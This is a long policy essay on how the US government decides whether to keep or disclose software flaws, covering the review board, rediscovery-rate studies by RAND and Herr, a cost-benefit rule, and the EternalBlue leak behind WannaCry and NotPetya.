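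Nobody outside the government knows whether *r* is above or below one. Under the charter, officials are supposed to favor disclosure when many people depend on a product, which lowers *r*. But foreign targets mostly run the same popular software as everyone else, so flaws in it are also valuable for intelligence, which raises *r*. Even officials who have seen the files may struggle to measure how widely a product is used. Moussouris said that even Microsoft finds it hard to know how many resellers have built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

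The figures also don't reflect severity, since a flaw that crashes a program and a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine each count as one. They leave out flaws that never reach the board, such as those bought under a non-disclosure agreement.

### The Windows flaw the NSA took credit for

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2020-0601, and credited the NSA with reporting it. The flaw was in the part of Windows 10 and recent versions of Windows Server that checks digital certificates, which show who runs a website or wrote a program.

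Some certificates use elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner picks a secret number *d* and multiplies a standard point *G* on a curve by it to get a public key, *Q* = *dG*. Working backwards from *Q* to *d* is impractical. When Windows compared a certificate with one it already trusted, it checked that *Q* matched but not that the certificate used the standard *G*. An attacker could replace *G* with *Q* and use 1 as the secret number, since *Q* = 1 × *Q*. Windows would accept the attacker's signature as the trusted owner's, so a malicious program could pass as an update from a reputable company.

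Anne Neuberger, who then led the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, told reporters that the agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before but had never let the company name it as the source. The disclosure is evidence in the agency's favor, because the NSA gave up a flaw that spies could have used and that affected hundreds of millions of machines. Researchers published working exploits within about two days, so the disclosure also put owners who were slow to patch at some risk.

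The Windows 10 disclosure is poor evidence of how often the NSA discloses flaws. If the agency found ten comparable flaws a year and each had a 90% chance of being disclosed, it would almost certainly have at least one to publicize. If each had only a 20% chance, the probability of at least one disclosure would still be 89%. One publicized disclosure therefore barely helps an outsider tell which rate is closer to the truth. The announcement also didn't show how long the NSA had known about the flaw. The US military used Windows 10 too, so the flaw exposed the agency's own customers.

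The NSA has taken credit several times since. In December 2020 VMware, which makes software for running corporate networks, credited it with reporting a flaw that Russian state hackers were already using. The agency gave up little there, because a rival had the flaw too. A more impressive case came in April 2021, when Microsoft credited the NSA with reporting four flaws in Exchange, its email server program, some of which let an attacker in without a password. In 2022 Microsoft credited the NSA and Britain's NCSC with reporting another flaw in how Windows checks certificates. These cases show that the agency gives up some valuable flaws, but not what share, because it never announces the ones it keeps.

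### Who can see the rest

The House and Senate intelligence committees see more than the public does. A law Congress passed in December 2019 requires the Director of National Intelligence to send them a classified report every year. The report must include how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many of those the government disclosed, and how many it excluded from review, by category. Members can subtract disclosures from submissions to estimate roughly how many flaws the government kept or hasn't decided on. The report doesn't have to cover how severe the flaws were, how many systems they affected, or how long an agency used a flaw before reporting it.

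An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the reports are not enough for proper oversight, and that the public can't learn how many decisions are unanimous or how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones. Without naming any product, officials could publish the typical number of days between finding a flaw and reporting it, which would answer much of the question about flaws the NSA uses before reporting them.

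Each report must also have an unclassified appendix, which the director has had to publish since 2022. It should give the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. According to Zero Day, there should be appendices going back to 2018. Only the one for fiscal 2023 had come out when Zetter wrote, and no later one appears to be public as of October 2026. The fiscal 2023 appendix lacks the number of patched flaws because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This is strange, since under the charter the agency that reports a flaw is supposed to follow up with the maker.

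Congress gets much more detail about flaws bought through foreign sellers. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the heads of the CIA and the NSA to report on these purchases each year, including what each flaw is, what it cost, where it came from and whether the agencies plan to use it. The reports may cover some of the purchases that secrecy agreements keep from the board. The requirement doesn't cover American sellers, and it runs only through 2026.

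Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, are better placed than committee members to find a flaw that an agency should have submitted and didn't, because they can read classified files and interview the staff who found it. The 2019 law gives them no role in checking the process. An inspector general at the NSA could check the agency's decisions about what to submit, but would have less evidence for judging whether the board was right to overrule Homeland Security.

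The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, may examine a related question. In August 2026, Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked it to investigate the government's use of spyware and hacking tools (Starks, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*, 2026). The request covers the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and immigration investigators, including how they buy such tools and keep them from leaking (SC Media, *Senator Wyden seeks review of federal law enforcement hacking tools*, 2026). Because the request concerns law enforcement, an audit on those terms would reveal little about the NSA.

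### Should the process be law?

In May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives introduced the PATCH Act. The bill would have established the review board in law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security, the official most responsible for defense, its chair. Neither chamber passed it. The White House published the board's charter that November, which probably made legislation less urgent. Two years later, Congress enacted the duty to report but left decisions about which flaws to disclose to executive policy.

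Supporters of a statute point out that a president can easily change a policy. The Trump administration has promised more offensive hacking, and Healey told Zero Day that he could "easily imagine" the default shifting to keeping flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. The 2019 law requires notice to the intelligence committees only when an intelligence agency significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. By its terms, the law would not require notice of a change in how the board weighs those flaws.

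One argument against a statute is that the process has often needed fixing, and Congress might take years to amend a list of members or a deadline. In 2016 Healey, following former White House officials Rob Knake and Ari Schwartz, preferred an executive order. An order would have more standing than a policy document and be quicker to revise than a statute, but a later president could revoke it just as quickly.

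A statute would also leave the hardest judgment to the officials who make it now. Congress could require disclosure unless there is an "overriding interest" in secrecy, but those officials would decide in secret what counts as overriding, and a hospital that never learns of a flaw can't sue over it. The reporting law isn't encouraging either, since it calls for two unclassified numbers a year and the only appendix released so far contains just one of them.

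I think the case for a statute is still stronger, mainly because a statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the board or drop the defensive departments from it. It would do less to change how the board votes. Lawmakers have turned their attention to the number of flaws that AI can find. In May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*, 35 House members asked the White House for a plan to handle them. They did not ask for a law governing which flaws the government may keep.

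## When is keeping a flaw secret worth the risk?

Officials who disagree about whether to keep a flaw secret mostly disagree about three quantities: what the government would gain by using it for another year (*V*), the probability that an adversary obtains it during that year (*p*), and the harm the adversary would then do (*H*). The government is better off keeping the flaw while *V* is greater than *p* × *H*, and disclosing it once *V* falls below that.

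Suppose, using invented figures for the imagined flaw in the file-sharing server, that the rival ministry's correspondence is worth $20 million a year to the United States, and that criminals who got hold of the flaw would do $200 million of damage to hospitals. Keeping the flaw secret breaks even if the chance of criminals getting it is 20/200, or 10% a year. If the true chance is 5%, the expected harm is $10 million a year and secrecy is worth the risk, but at 15% the expected harm is $30 million and it isn't.

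The answer can also change with time. In the first year, NSA operators might copy the ministry's archive and install other ways in. After that, the flaw could be worth only $10 million a year, less than the $12 million expected harm at a 6% chance, so the government should use the flaw for a year and then report it.

### What officials can measure

*V* is the gain over what the agency could learn by other means. The agency knows what it has collected through a flaw but has no obvious way to put a dollar value on intelligence such as a foreign minister's letters. The cost of another way in sets a rough ceiling on *V*, provided the agency can get one in time. RAND has estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or at most $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide partly because nobody knows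 how long the underlying flaws will last.

*H* should include only the harm that disclosure would prevent. If a hospital never installs patches, reporting the flaw prevents no harm there. *H* also depends on who obtains the flaw. A foreign spy service would probably use it quietly against a few targets, while a criminal gang might use it against every hospital it could reach. Officials can estimate how many machines run the program, but they mostly have to guess the damage per machine until an attack happens.

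Researchers have data on only one part of *p*, the chance of rediscovery. An adversary can also steal a flaw or copy it after catching the agency using it, so even an exact rediscovery rate would understate *p*.

### RAND's 207 exploits

Zetter cited *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017) on the long lives of secret flaws. The two RAND researchers obtained records of 207 exploits that a private group, which they called BUSBY, had developed between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a stand-in for what a skilled state agency might hold. The group had withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share.

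For each exploit, they checked whether anyone outside the group had since found the flaw and made it public. By March 2016, outsiders had found and disclosed 75 of the 207, which usually led to a patch, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight itself. Developers had removed another 21, apparently without noticing them, while rewriting code for unrelated reasons.

Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so a simple average of the known lifetimes would have been too short. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They applied it to the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were clearly either still secret or found by outsiders. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, half lasted less than about five years,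 and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half.

They calculated the rediscovery rate differently. An agency would presumably remove dead flaws from its stockpile periodically, so they divided the 14 years into one-year periods, removed the dead flaws at the start of each, and calculated the share of the remaining flaws that died by the end. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

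The two results are hard to reconcile. If a flaw has the same chance of dying every year, an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13.5%, more than twice the median rate of 5.7%. Part of the difference arises because the yearly calculation included flaws that rewrites had removed and flaws whose status was uncertain, while the lifetime calculation left both out. The median also hides bad years. The standard deviation of the yearly rates was 6.79 points, larger than the median, so in some years outsiders must have found far more than 6%. RAND's data are therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from 5.7% to about 13%.

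### Counting duplicate reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used 2,679 records of flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of them for high or critical flaws. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. In practice, this captures only repeat reports made before the patch, because few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed.

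| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The first version, published that July, gave higher rates for both browsers. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, acknowledged mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Google's database, but some of these marked repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automated testing system. Checking the records by hand lowered the Chrome rate by about three percentage points and the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14%.

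The revision also dropped the suggestion that secret NSA flaws that others had rediscovered might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues had calculated this by combining their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile. They withdrew it because nobody outside the government knows how the NSA's flaws differ from ordinary ones. Herr had told CyberScoop in July that if the rate was so high, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more closely. The revised rates are lower but still well above RAND's.

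### Why the rates differ

The two sets of flaws come from different kinds of search. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often look in the same places at the same time, sometimes with the same automated tools and for the same cash rewards. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws they could turn into working exploits, and about 60% of their collection was in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Herr's data come entirely from open-source software, and many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in practice, which would make them useless to an intelligence agency.

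Some flaws also seem to be much easier to find than others. Herr and colleagues noted that about 30% of the rediscovered Android flaws had two or more duplicate reports. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, a Poisson calculation would predict only about 12%. For Chrome, the observed figure is about 20% and the predicted one about 6%. Differences in how long each flaw stayed open could explain some of the excess, but the most likely cause is a group of easy flaws that many people find. An agency with skilled staff probably holds a larger share of hard-to-find flaws, which supports the lower rate.

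Other problems with the Herr data make rediscovery look rarer than it is. Criminals don't report what they find, and companies often fail to record a second report. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL's code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so its 3.5% rediscovery rate leaves Heartbleed out. The OpenSSL sample is also only 57 flaws, and a true rate of 10% would produce two or fewer duplicates in a sample that size about one time in 15.

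The measuring periods differ too. The Herr figures follow each flaw from its first report, while RAND's 90-day periods include flaws of every age, many of which had already survived for years. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Within three months, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been rediscovered, against less than 1% in RAND's 90-day periods. Herr and colleagues thought this gap too large for the different samples alone to explain, but the different measuring periods may also account for part of it.

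Neither study measures the chance that an adversary finds the flaw, which the rule depends on. Ablon and Bogart had no records from hostile governments or criminals, so they used public discovery as a substitute, an assumption they called weak. Healey likewise objected in The Intercept (2017) that their RAND study counted the flaws people had made public but missed those that other states or criminals were keeping secret.

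Public discovery is an odd substitute for secret discovery because it usually removes the danger. If a Google researcher finds the server flaw and the vendor patches it, the NSA loses a tool and the hospitals are safer. The harm comes when a foreign spy service finds the flaw and keeps quiet, which would not appear in either set of data. Public discovery is a good guide to secret discovery only if public researchers and foreign spies search in similar ways. A foreign service might find more of the NSA's flaws than the public does, because it employs people with similar skills and wants flaws that work as weapons, or it might find fewer, because it attacks different targets.

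### From one flaw to a stockpile

Even a small yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw adds up over the flaw's life. If the chance is *p* each year, the chance of discovery within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this to one flaw and to a stock of 50, near the top of Healey's estimate of what the US government holds. It assumes that discoveries are independent and that the agency adds nothing to the stock. The 1% row shows what would happen if adversaries found far fewer of the government's flaws than the public does.

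| Yearly chance | One flaw: found within five years | 50 flaws: expected number found in the first year | 50 flaws: chance that someone finds at least one in the first year | 50 flaws: expected number found within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 39% | 2 |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 2.9 | 95% | 13 |
| 12.7% (Herr, all software) | 49% | 6.4 | 99.9% | 25 |
| 20% (close to Herr's Android rate) | 67% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 34 |

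An official could reasonably say of any one flaw that nobody else is likely to find it this year. But even at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, others would find, on average, about three flaws a year in a stock of fifty. This matters because the review board considers flaws one at a time, and nothing in the public charter requires it to consider the total.

The last row probably overstates the long-run risk, because outsiders find the easiest flaws first. If they find 20 of 100 flaws in the first year, and each of the other 80 has only a 2% chance of being found in each later year, they will have found about 26 after five years. A constant rate of 20% a year would give 67. The exploits RAND studied show only a mild effect of this kind. Their survival figures imply that outsiders found about 17% a year during the first 18 months and between 11% and 14% a year after that, so a constant rate is a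 fair approximation for flaws that professionals have selected.

The table also counts risk only from the day the agency finds the flaw, although an adversary may have found it earlier. If the server flaw existed for three years before the NSA noticed it, and a foreign service had a 5.7% chance of finding it in each of those years, there is a 16% chance that the service already had it. That is nearly three times the risk that another year of secrecy would add.

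### Does one repair make much difference?

How much disclosure protects people also depends on how many other flaws the program has. If there are only a few, each repair removes a substantial share of the ways in, but if there are many, an attacker who loses one can find another and the repair makes little difference.

Suppose an attacker finds, on average, half a flaw per year in a program. If the program has two flaws, the attacker has a 25% chance of finding each that year and a 44% chance of finding at least one. Repairing one cuts the chance of finding any to 25%. If the program has 100 flaws, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding each and a 39.4% chance of finding at least one. Repairing one cuts the chance of finding any to 39.1%.

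Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, argued in 2005 that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit. Andy Ozment replied the same year, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credited more than one discoverer. He found that just under 8% of the flaws had been rediscovered, which suggested that the supply of flaws was finite. In 2006 Ozment and Stuart Schechter estimated that OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful programming, had at most 33 reported flaws per million lines of code.

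Bruce Schneier, one of Herr's co-authors, argued in 2014 that flaws were plentiful, so two searchers would seldom find the same one. That year the security researcher Dan Geer said they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market. If Geer was right, a government that bought up flaws and reported them all could leave its adversaries with few to use.

The answer probably varies by product. Herr and colleagues mention a simulation by Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel that gave a 9% rediscovery rate for immature software and under 1% for mature software. Flaws look dense in Chrome, where people reported nearly 1,800 serious ones in the public release over about nine years, but Google keeps adding code and may be adding flaws about as fast as it removes them. A factory controller program that rarely changes could have few flaws left even if it started with many.

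The density of flaws doesn't settle whether to keep one secret. It is usually an argument for secrecy, because when flaws are plentiful, an adversary is unlikely to find the same one and loses little when a company repairs it. But plentiful flaws are also easy for the NSA to replace, which lowers *V*. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. On that view, the NSA could report the server flaw and soon have another way into the ministry. The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is hard for the agency to replace and hard for anyone else to find.

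Ablon and Bogart concluded that because exploits last so long, an agency might need only a few for each product and could report the rest. They added that reporting one flaw often leads researchers to similar ones nearby, so the agency should avoid reporting flaws close to any it wants to keep secret.

### When two governments follow the same rule

Foreign governments also decide whether to keep flaws in the same software secret, and their choices affect each other. The rule so far does not account for this, because it treats the adversary as a fixed danger. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, presents two models based on game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices. In both, countries must either protect themselves by sharing what they know about flaws or seek an advantage in attack.

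In a simple game with invented numbers, two countries use the same program, and each has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. A country that finds the flaw and keeps it secret gains $1 million by spying on the other, which loses $5 million. If either country discloses the flaw, the program's maker fixes it and neither country gains or loses.

Suppose the United States has found the flaw. If it keeps the flaw secret, it gains $1 million and runs a 10% risk of losing $5 million, so it comes out $500,000 ahead on average. The other country reasons the same way. But before either starts looking, each has a 10% chance of gaining $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $5 million, so each expects to lose $400,000. Each follows the decision rule correctly, but both would be better off if both always disclosed, because neither counts the harm it does to the other.

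A promise to disclose could fix this, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping it. If the United States disclosed every flaw it found, it would be $500,000 worse off on each one unless it persuaded the other side to do the same. This is close to what Rob Joyce meant by unilateral disarmament.

The game's result depends heavily on its payoffs. If the victim lost only $800,000, mutual spying would leave both countries slightly ahead, and the problem would disappear. The game also treats the two countries as identical, although the United States may have more computers to lose, which would favor disclosure, and a better-equipped spy agency, which would favor secrecy. It leaves out criminals, whom no agreement between governments would bind.

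### The case for keeping flaws

David Aitel and Matt Tait doubt that American and adversary stockpiles overlap, which amounts to claiming that *p* is close to zero. They also doubt that a committee can judge such matters, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* quotes them describing as "a miasma of technical and operational dilemmas." According to the article, if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to share what the NSA holds. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Tait said that RAND had brought "cold hard data" to a debate full of assertions and anecdotes.

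RAND's data support keeping only some flaws secret. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the government should keep any flaw whose yearly value is more than about a seventeenth of the harm it could do in an adversary's hands. At Herr's 12.7%, the value has to exceed about an eighth of the harm. A flaw in a rival's specialised military software would pass either test, but a flaw in a program that runs in thousands of hospitals could fail both. Such flaws are attractive because they last a long time on average, but that also gives adversaries more time to find them.

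Another argument for keeping flaws secret is that attackers mostly don't need them. Ablon and Bogart accept that many attacks, perhaps most, use flaws for which a patch exists but has not been installed. A hospital six months behind on its patches is in more danger from those flaws than from the ones the NSA keeps secret. The argument is weaker for organisations that keep up with their patches, because a zero-day is one of the few ways an attacker could get in.

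The evidence for the NOBUS judgment is weaker. The judgment is useful only if officials can tell in advance which flaws others will not find. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by the type of flaw, the platform, whether the source code was public, and how the exploit reached its target. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on how long a flaw stayed secret. With only 127 exploits, they could have missed a real effect, and NSA specialists may notice things that such broad categories leave out. One former manager of exploit developers told RAND that the best sign a flaw would stay secret for a long time was finding it in a kind of code that other researchers had already searched thoroughly. That is plausible, but RAND didn't test it.

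This evidence has little bearing on Michael Hayden's version of NOBUS, in which only a government can afford the computers needed to use a weakness. Almost all the flaws in the RAND and Herr data were mistakes in code that a skilled person could find and exploit with ordinary equipment. The only public sample of flaws the NSA held comes from the 2017 leak. Herr and colleagues counted five serious ones and noted that someone else had already found and used one of them. They warned against reading much into that rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection had leaked.

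For flaws in ordinary software, the evidence supports something like "probably nobody else this quarter" rather than "nobody but us". Even that depends on how the agency got the flaw. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers. Two stopped working when developers rewrote the code, and outsiders found the flaws behind the other seven after an average of 521 days. Nine is a very small sample, but when an agency buys a flaw, the seller already knows about it and has advertised it. Under the charter, a purchase with a secrecy agreement can also bypass the review board, so the other departments may never discuss some of the flaws least likely to stay secret.

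## What happened when the NSA lost EternalBlue?

Even if an agency is right that nobody else will find a flaw, someone can steal its exploit for that flaw. This happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and within eleven weeks North Korean and Russian hackers had used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

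### More than five years of use

EternalBlue exploited a bug in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker who could reach a machine over the network could take control of it without a password or a click from its user. The imagined file-server flaw works similarly, but the program EternalBlue attacked came with Windows, so it was on office computers as well as servers.

Most of what is public about the NSA's side comes from a May 2017 Washington Post report by Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg, reprinted in other papers, including the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Former employees spoke to the Post anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to its questions. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years, which puts its first use around the start of 2012 or earlier. *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*,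 on Schneier on Security, dates the discovery of the flaw only to some time before 2014.

Early versions crashed target computers so often that staff nicknamed the tool "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen Windows shows when it fails. Operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The agency took a few years to make the tool more stable. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

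Staff also knew what would happen if they lost it. The second employee feared that a target might notice the exploit and use it on American networks, which would have left the whole Department of Defense open to attack. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. SC Magazine reported that staff "advocated" disclosure, but the Post's sources described only a discussion. Nobody has said publicly who took which side or how close officials came to telling Microsoft.

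It is also unclear whether any other department had a say. The 2010 interagency policy exempted the flaw if the NSA had found it before that February, and officials hardly used the policy before 2014. Even after 2014, no publicly known rule required them to reconsider a flaw they had already decided to keep. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concludes that the NSA weighed disclosure through the interagency process only when it could no longer prevent a leak. That may be right, but the Post's account doesn't rule out an earlier review that ended in a decision to keep the flaw.

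### From the first leak to the patch

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 and posted a set of NSA tools, mostly for breaking into firewalls. EternalBlue was not among them. No government has publicly said who the group was or how it got the tools. Investigators soon found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge amount of classified material over many years, allegedly including almost all of the agency's hacking tools. Former officials said the tools the Shadow Brokers released were identical to ones he had taken. Martin later pleaded guilty to keeping classified material, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone.

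The first release started an argument inside the Obama administration about the rest of the collection. A former senior official said the exploits' intelligence value had fallen by then, so the government decided to have the NSA alert the companies whose products were affected. In effect, the theft changed the decision because it made secrecy less valuable and made it more likely that an adversary knew about the flaws.

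The public does not know when the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue. The Post reported only that it did so "eventually", after learning of the theft. Microsoft postponed its regular monthly patches in February 2017 and released the fix on 14 March, seven months after the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The NSA may have spent part of that time working out what the thieves had, and Microsoft may have spent part of it writing and testing the patch. Without the date of the warning, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the NSA caused.

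On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other Windows tools. The NSA had needed years to make the exploit reliable, and now anyone could download a working version.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, hackers released WannaCry, which encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that searched for other vulnerable machines, so it spread on its own. It infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries by a British count, though SC Magazine put the number of computers above 300,000 and Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea for the attack, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over it.

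The most detailed public account of the harm is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices, and the other 46 shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to records and systems they shared with an infected trust. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere.

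NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and, assuming the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments, estimated a total of about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but nobody systematically measured the effect of the delays, and the auditors found that the health department did not know what the disruption had cost.

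A security researcher limited the damage by registering a web address the same evening. WannaCry tried to contact that address before locking a computer, and stopped if it got an answer. The hospitals recovered quickly partly because the attackers had made the odd choice to include this check, so another worm built on the same exploit could probably have done more damage.

### NotPetya

Russian military hackers released NotPetya on 27 June. They planted it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and from there it spread to companies with offices or partners in the country. It showed a ransom demand, but it was built to destroy data, and victims who paid could not get their files back.

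NotPetya spread using EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others, including those with the March patch installed. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a company's whole network.

The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers (Fortune, 2018). According to a 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, just three victims, including a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost nearly $1 billion combined. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, put the worldwide cost above $10 billion. Most people quote his figure, but the government never published the calculation behind it, so the public evidence supports only "billions".

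Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected machines, since many of the largest known dollar losses fell on multinational companies. In February 2018 the British government and then the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack. The American statement, quoted by DW, described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too.

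Hackers working for North Korea, Russia and China have all used EternalBlue since the leak, according to a New York Times article that Task & Purpose quotes. The article also reported, citing unnamed experts, that EternalBlue was part of the attack that crippled Baltimore's city government in May 2019, more than two years after the patch. But a Maryland congressman said the NSA had told him it had no evidence that EternalBlue was involved.

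### Who or what was to blame?

The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years, failed to guard the exploit, and may have warned Microsoft late. Many computer owners then failed to install the patch. If any of these had gone differently, the damage would probably have been smaller, so some of it can be blamed on more than one failure.

The case against the owners is strongest for WannaCry. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which the March patch protected. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling trusts to install it. The health department had no formal way of checking whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly, even without the patch.

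But hospitals often had practical reasons for not patching. Some scanners had the older Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them. Trusts that had merged were running several versions of Windows at once. By the evening of 14 May, after two days of headlines, only 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. An agency that keeps a Windows flaw secret should expect many Windows users to be this slow to patch it.

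The harm that earlier disclosure would have prevented depends on how early it came. The table compares the actual patch with three that Microsoft might have issued if the NSA had reported the flaw sooner.

| Date of patch | Time before WannaCry | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, around the time the NSA was first using the exploit | About five years | Almost all Windows 7 machines would have had the repair, and Windows XP, still in regular support, would have received it too. WannaCry would have needed another way to spread |
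| Mid-2014, after the White House took over the process | About three years | Much the same for Windows 7, but Microsoft had just ended regular support for Windows XP |
| October 2016, after the Shadow Brokers' first release | About seven months | Fewer vulnerable machines, though some owners who ignored two alerts in the spring would have ignored earlier ones |
| 14 March 2017 (actual) | 59 days | Large numbers of supported machines still unpatched |

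Early disclosure would also have carried risks. In October 2008 Microsoft patched a different Windows flaw, and within weeks criminals had released Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw to infect millions of unpatched machines. Criminals might likewise have exploited EternalBlue's flaw after a 2012 patch. But they would have had to build the exploit themselves, and the NSA's trouble with crashes suggests this would have been hard.

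The Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release included other exploits for Windows file sharing, and Microsoft's patch that March repaired several related flaws together. If the NSA had reported only EternalBlue's flaw in 2012, WannaCry's makers might have used one of the others, unless Microsoft's engineers had found those while repairing the first. Disclosure would have done even less to prevent NotPetya, which could spread with stolen passwords alone. Russia was already attacking Ukraine's computers and had other tools.

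### Microsoft's complaint and the government's defense

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" and called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" requiring governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

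Smith accepted that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" because it had written the faulty code, and he also blamed customers who hadn't updated. He had an interest in shifting attention to the NSA. Microsoft could have patched Windows XP sooner, since it issued a patch the day after WannaCry struck despite having stopped supporting XP in 2014. An earlier patch would have helped only a minority of the NHS, where about 5% of the equipment still ran XP. The missile comparison is also imperfect, because a thief can copy an exploit and leave the original in place, so the agency may not notice the theft.

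Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that it was "nonsense" to think everything would be fine if the NSA disclosed every flaw it found. He said that doing so would be "unilateral disarmament", a phrase Rob Joyce used again when he published the charter that November. Ledgett's argument responds to Smith's proposal, which would have ended all retention, but not to the narrower complaint that the NSA should have disclosed this flaw, which affected most of the world's office computers.

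Other defenders pointed to what the government did after the theft. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, said the NSA had identified a risk and told Microsoft, which issued a patch. He thought the failure was that no senior official publicly told people how serious the risk was. The patch came out a month before the leak and limited the damage. Without it, only good firewalls would have protected Windows machines from WannaCry. A louder warning might also have alerted attackers, but any who had the stolen tools already knew about the flaw.

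Outsiders cannot judge how valuable EternalBlue was, because the intelligence it produced is secret. Former employees' praise for it is believable, since the wide use of Windows that endangered hospitals also gave the NSA many targets. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, made this point to the Post. He called the decision "a balancing act" and said the breadth of possible harm should count heavily against keeping such a flaw secret.

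Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA from 2005 to 2014, conceded that the government had to protect its tools better. Many officials drew the same lesson, which is convenient for them because it calls for better security without requiring a change in the policy on retaining exploits. Better security helps only if agencies can keep exploits secret for as long as they use them, and other cases suggest that this is difficult.

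### Was EternalBlue an exception?

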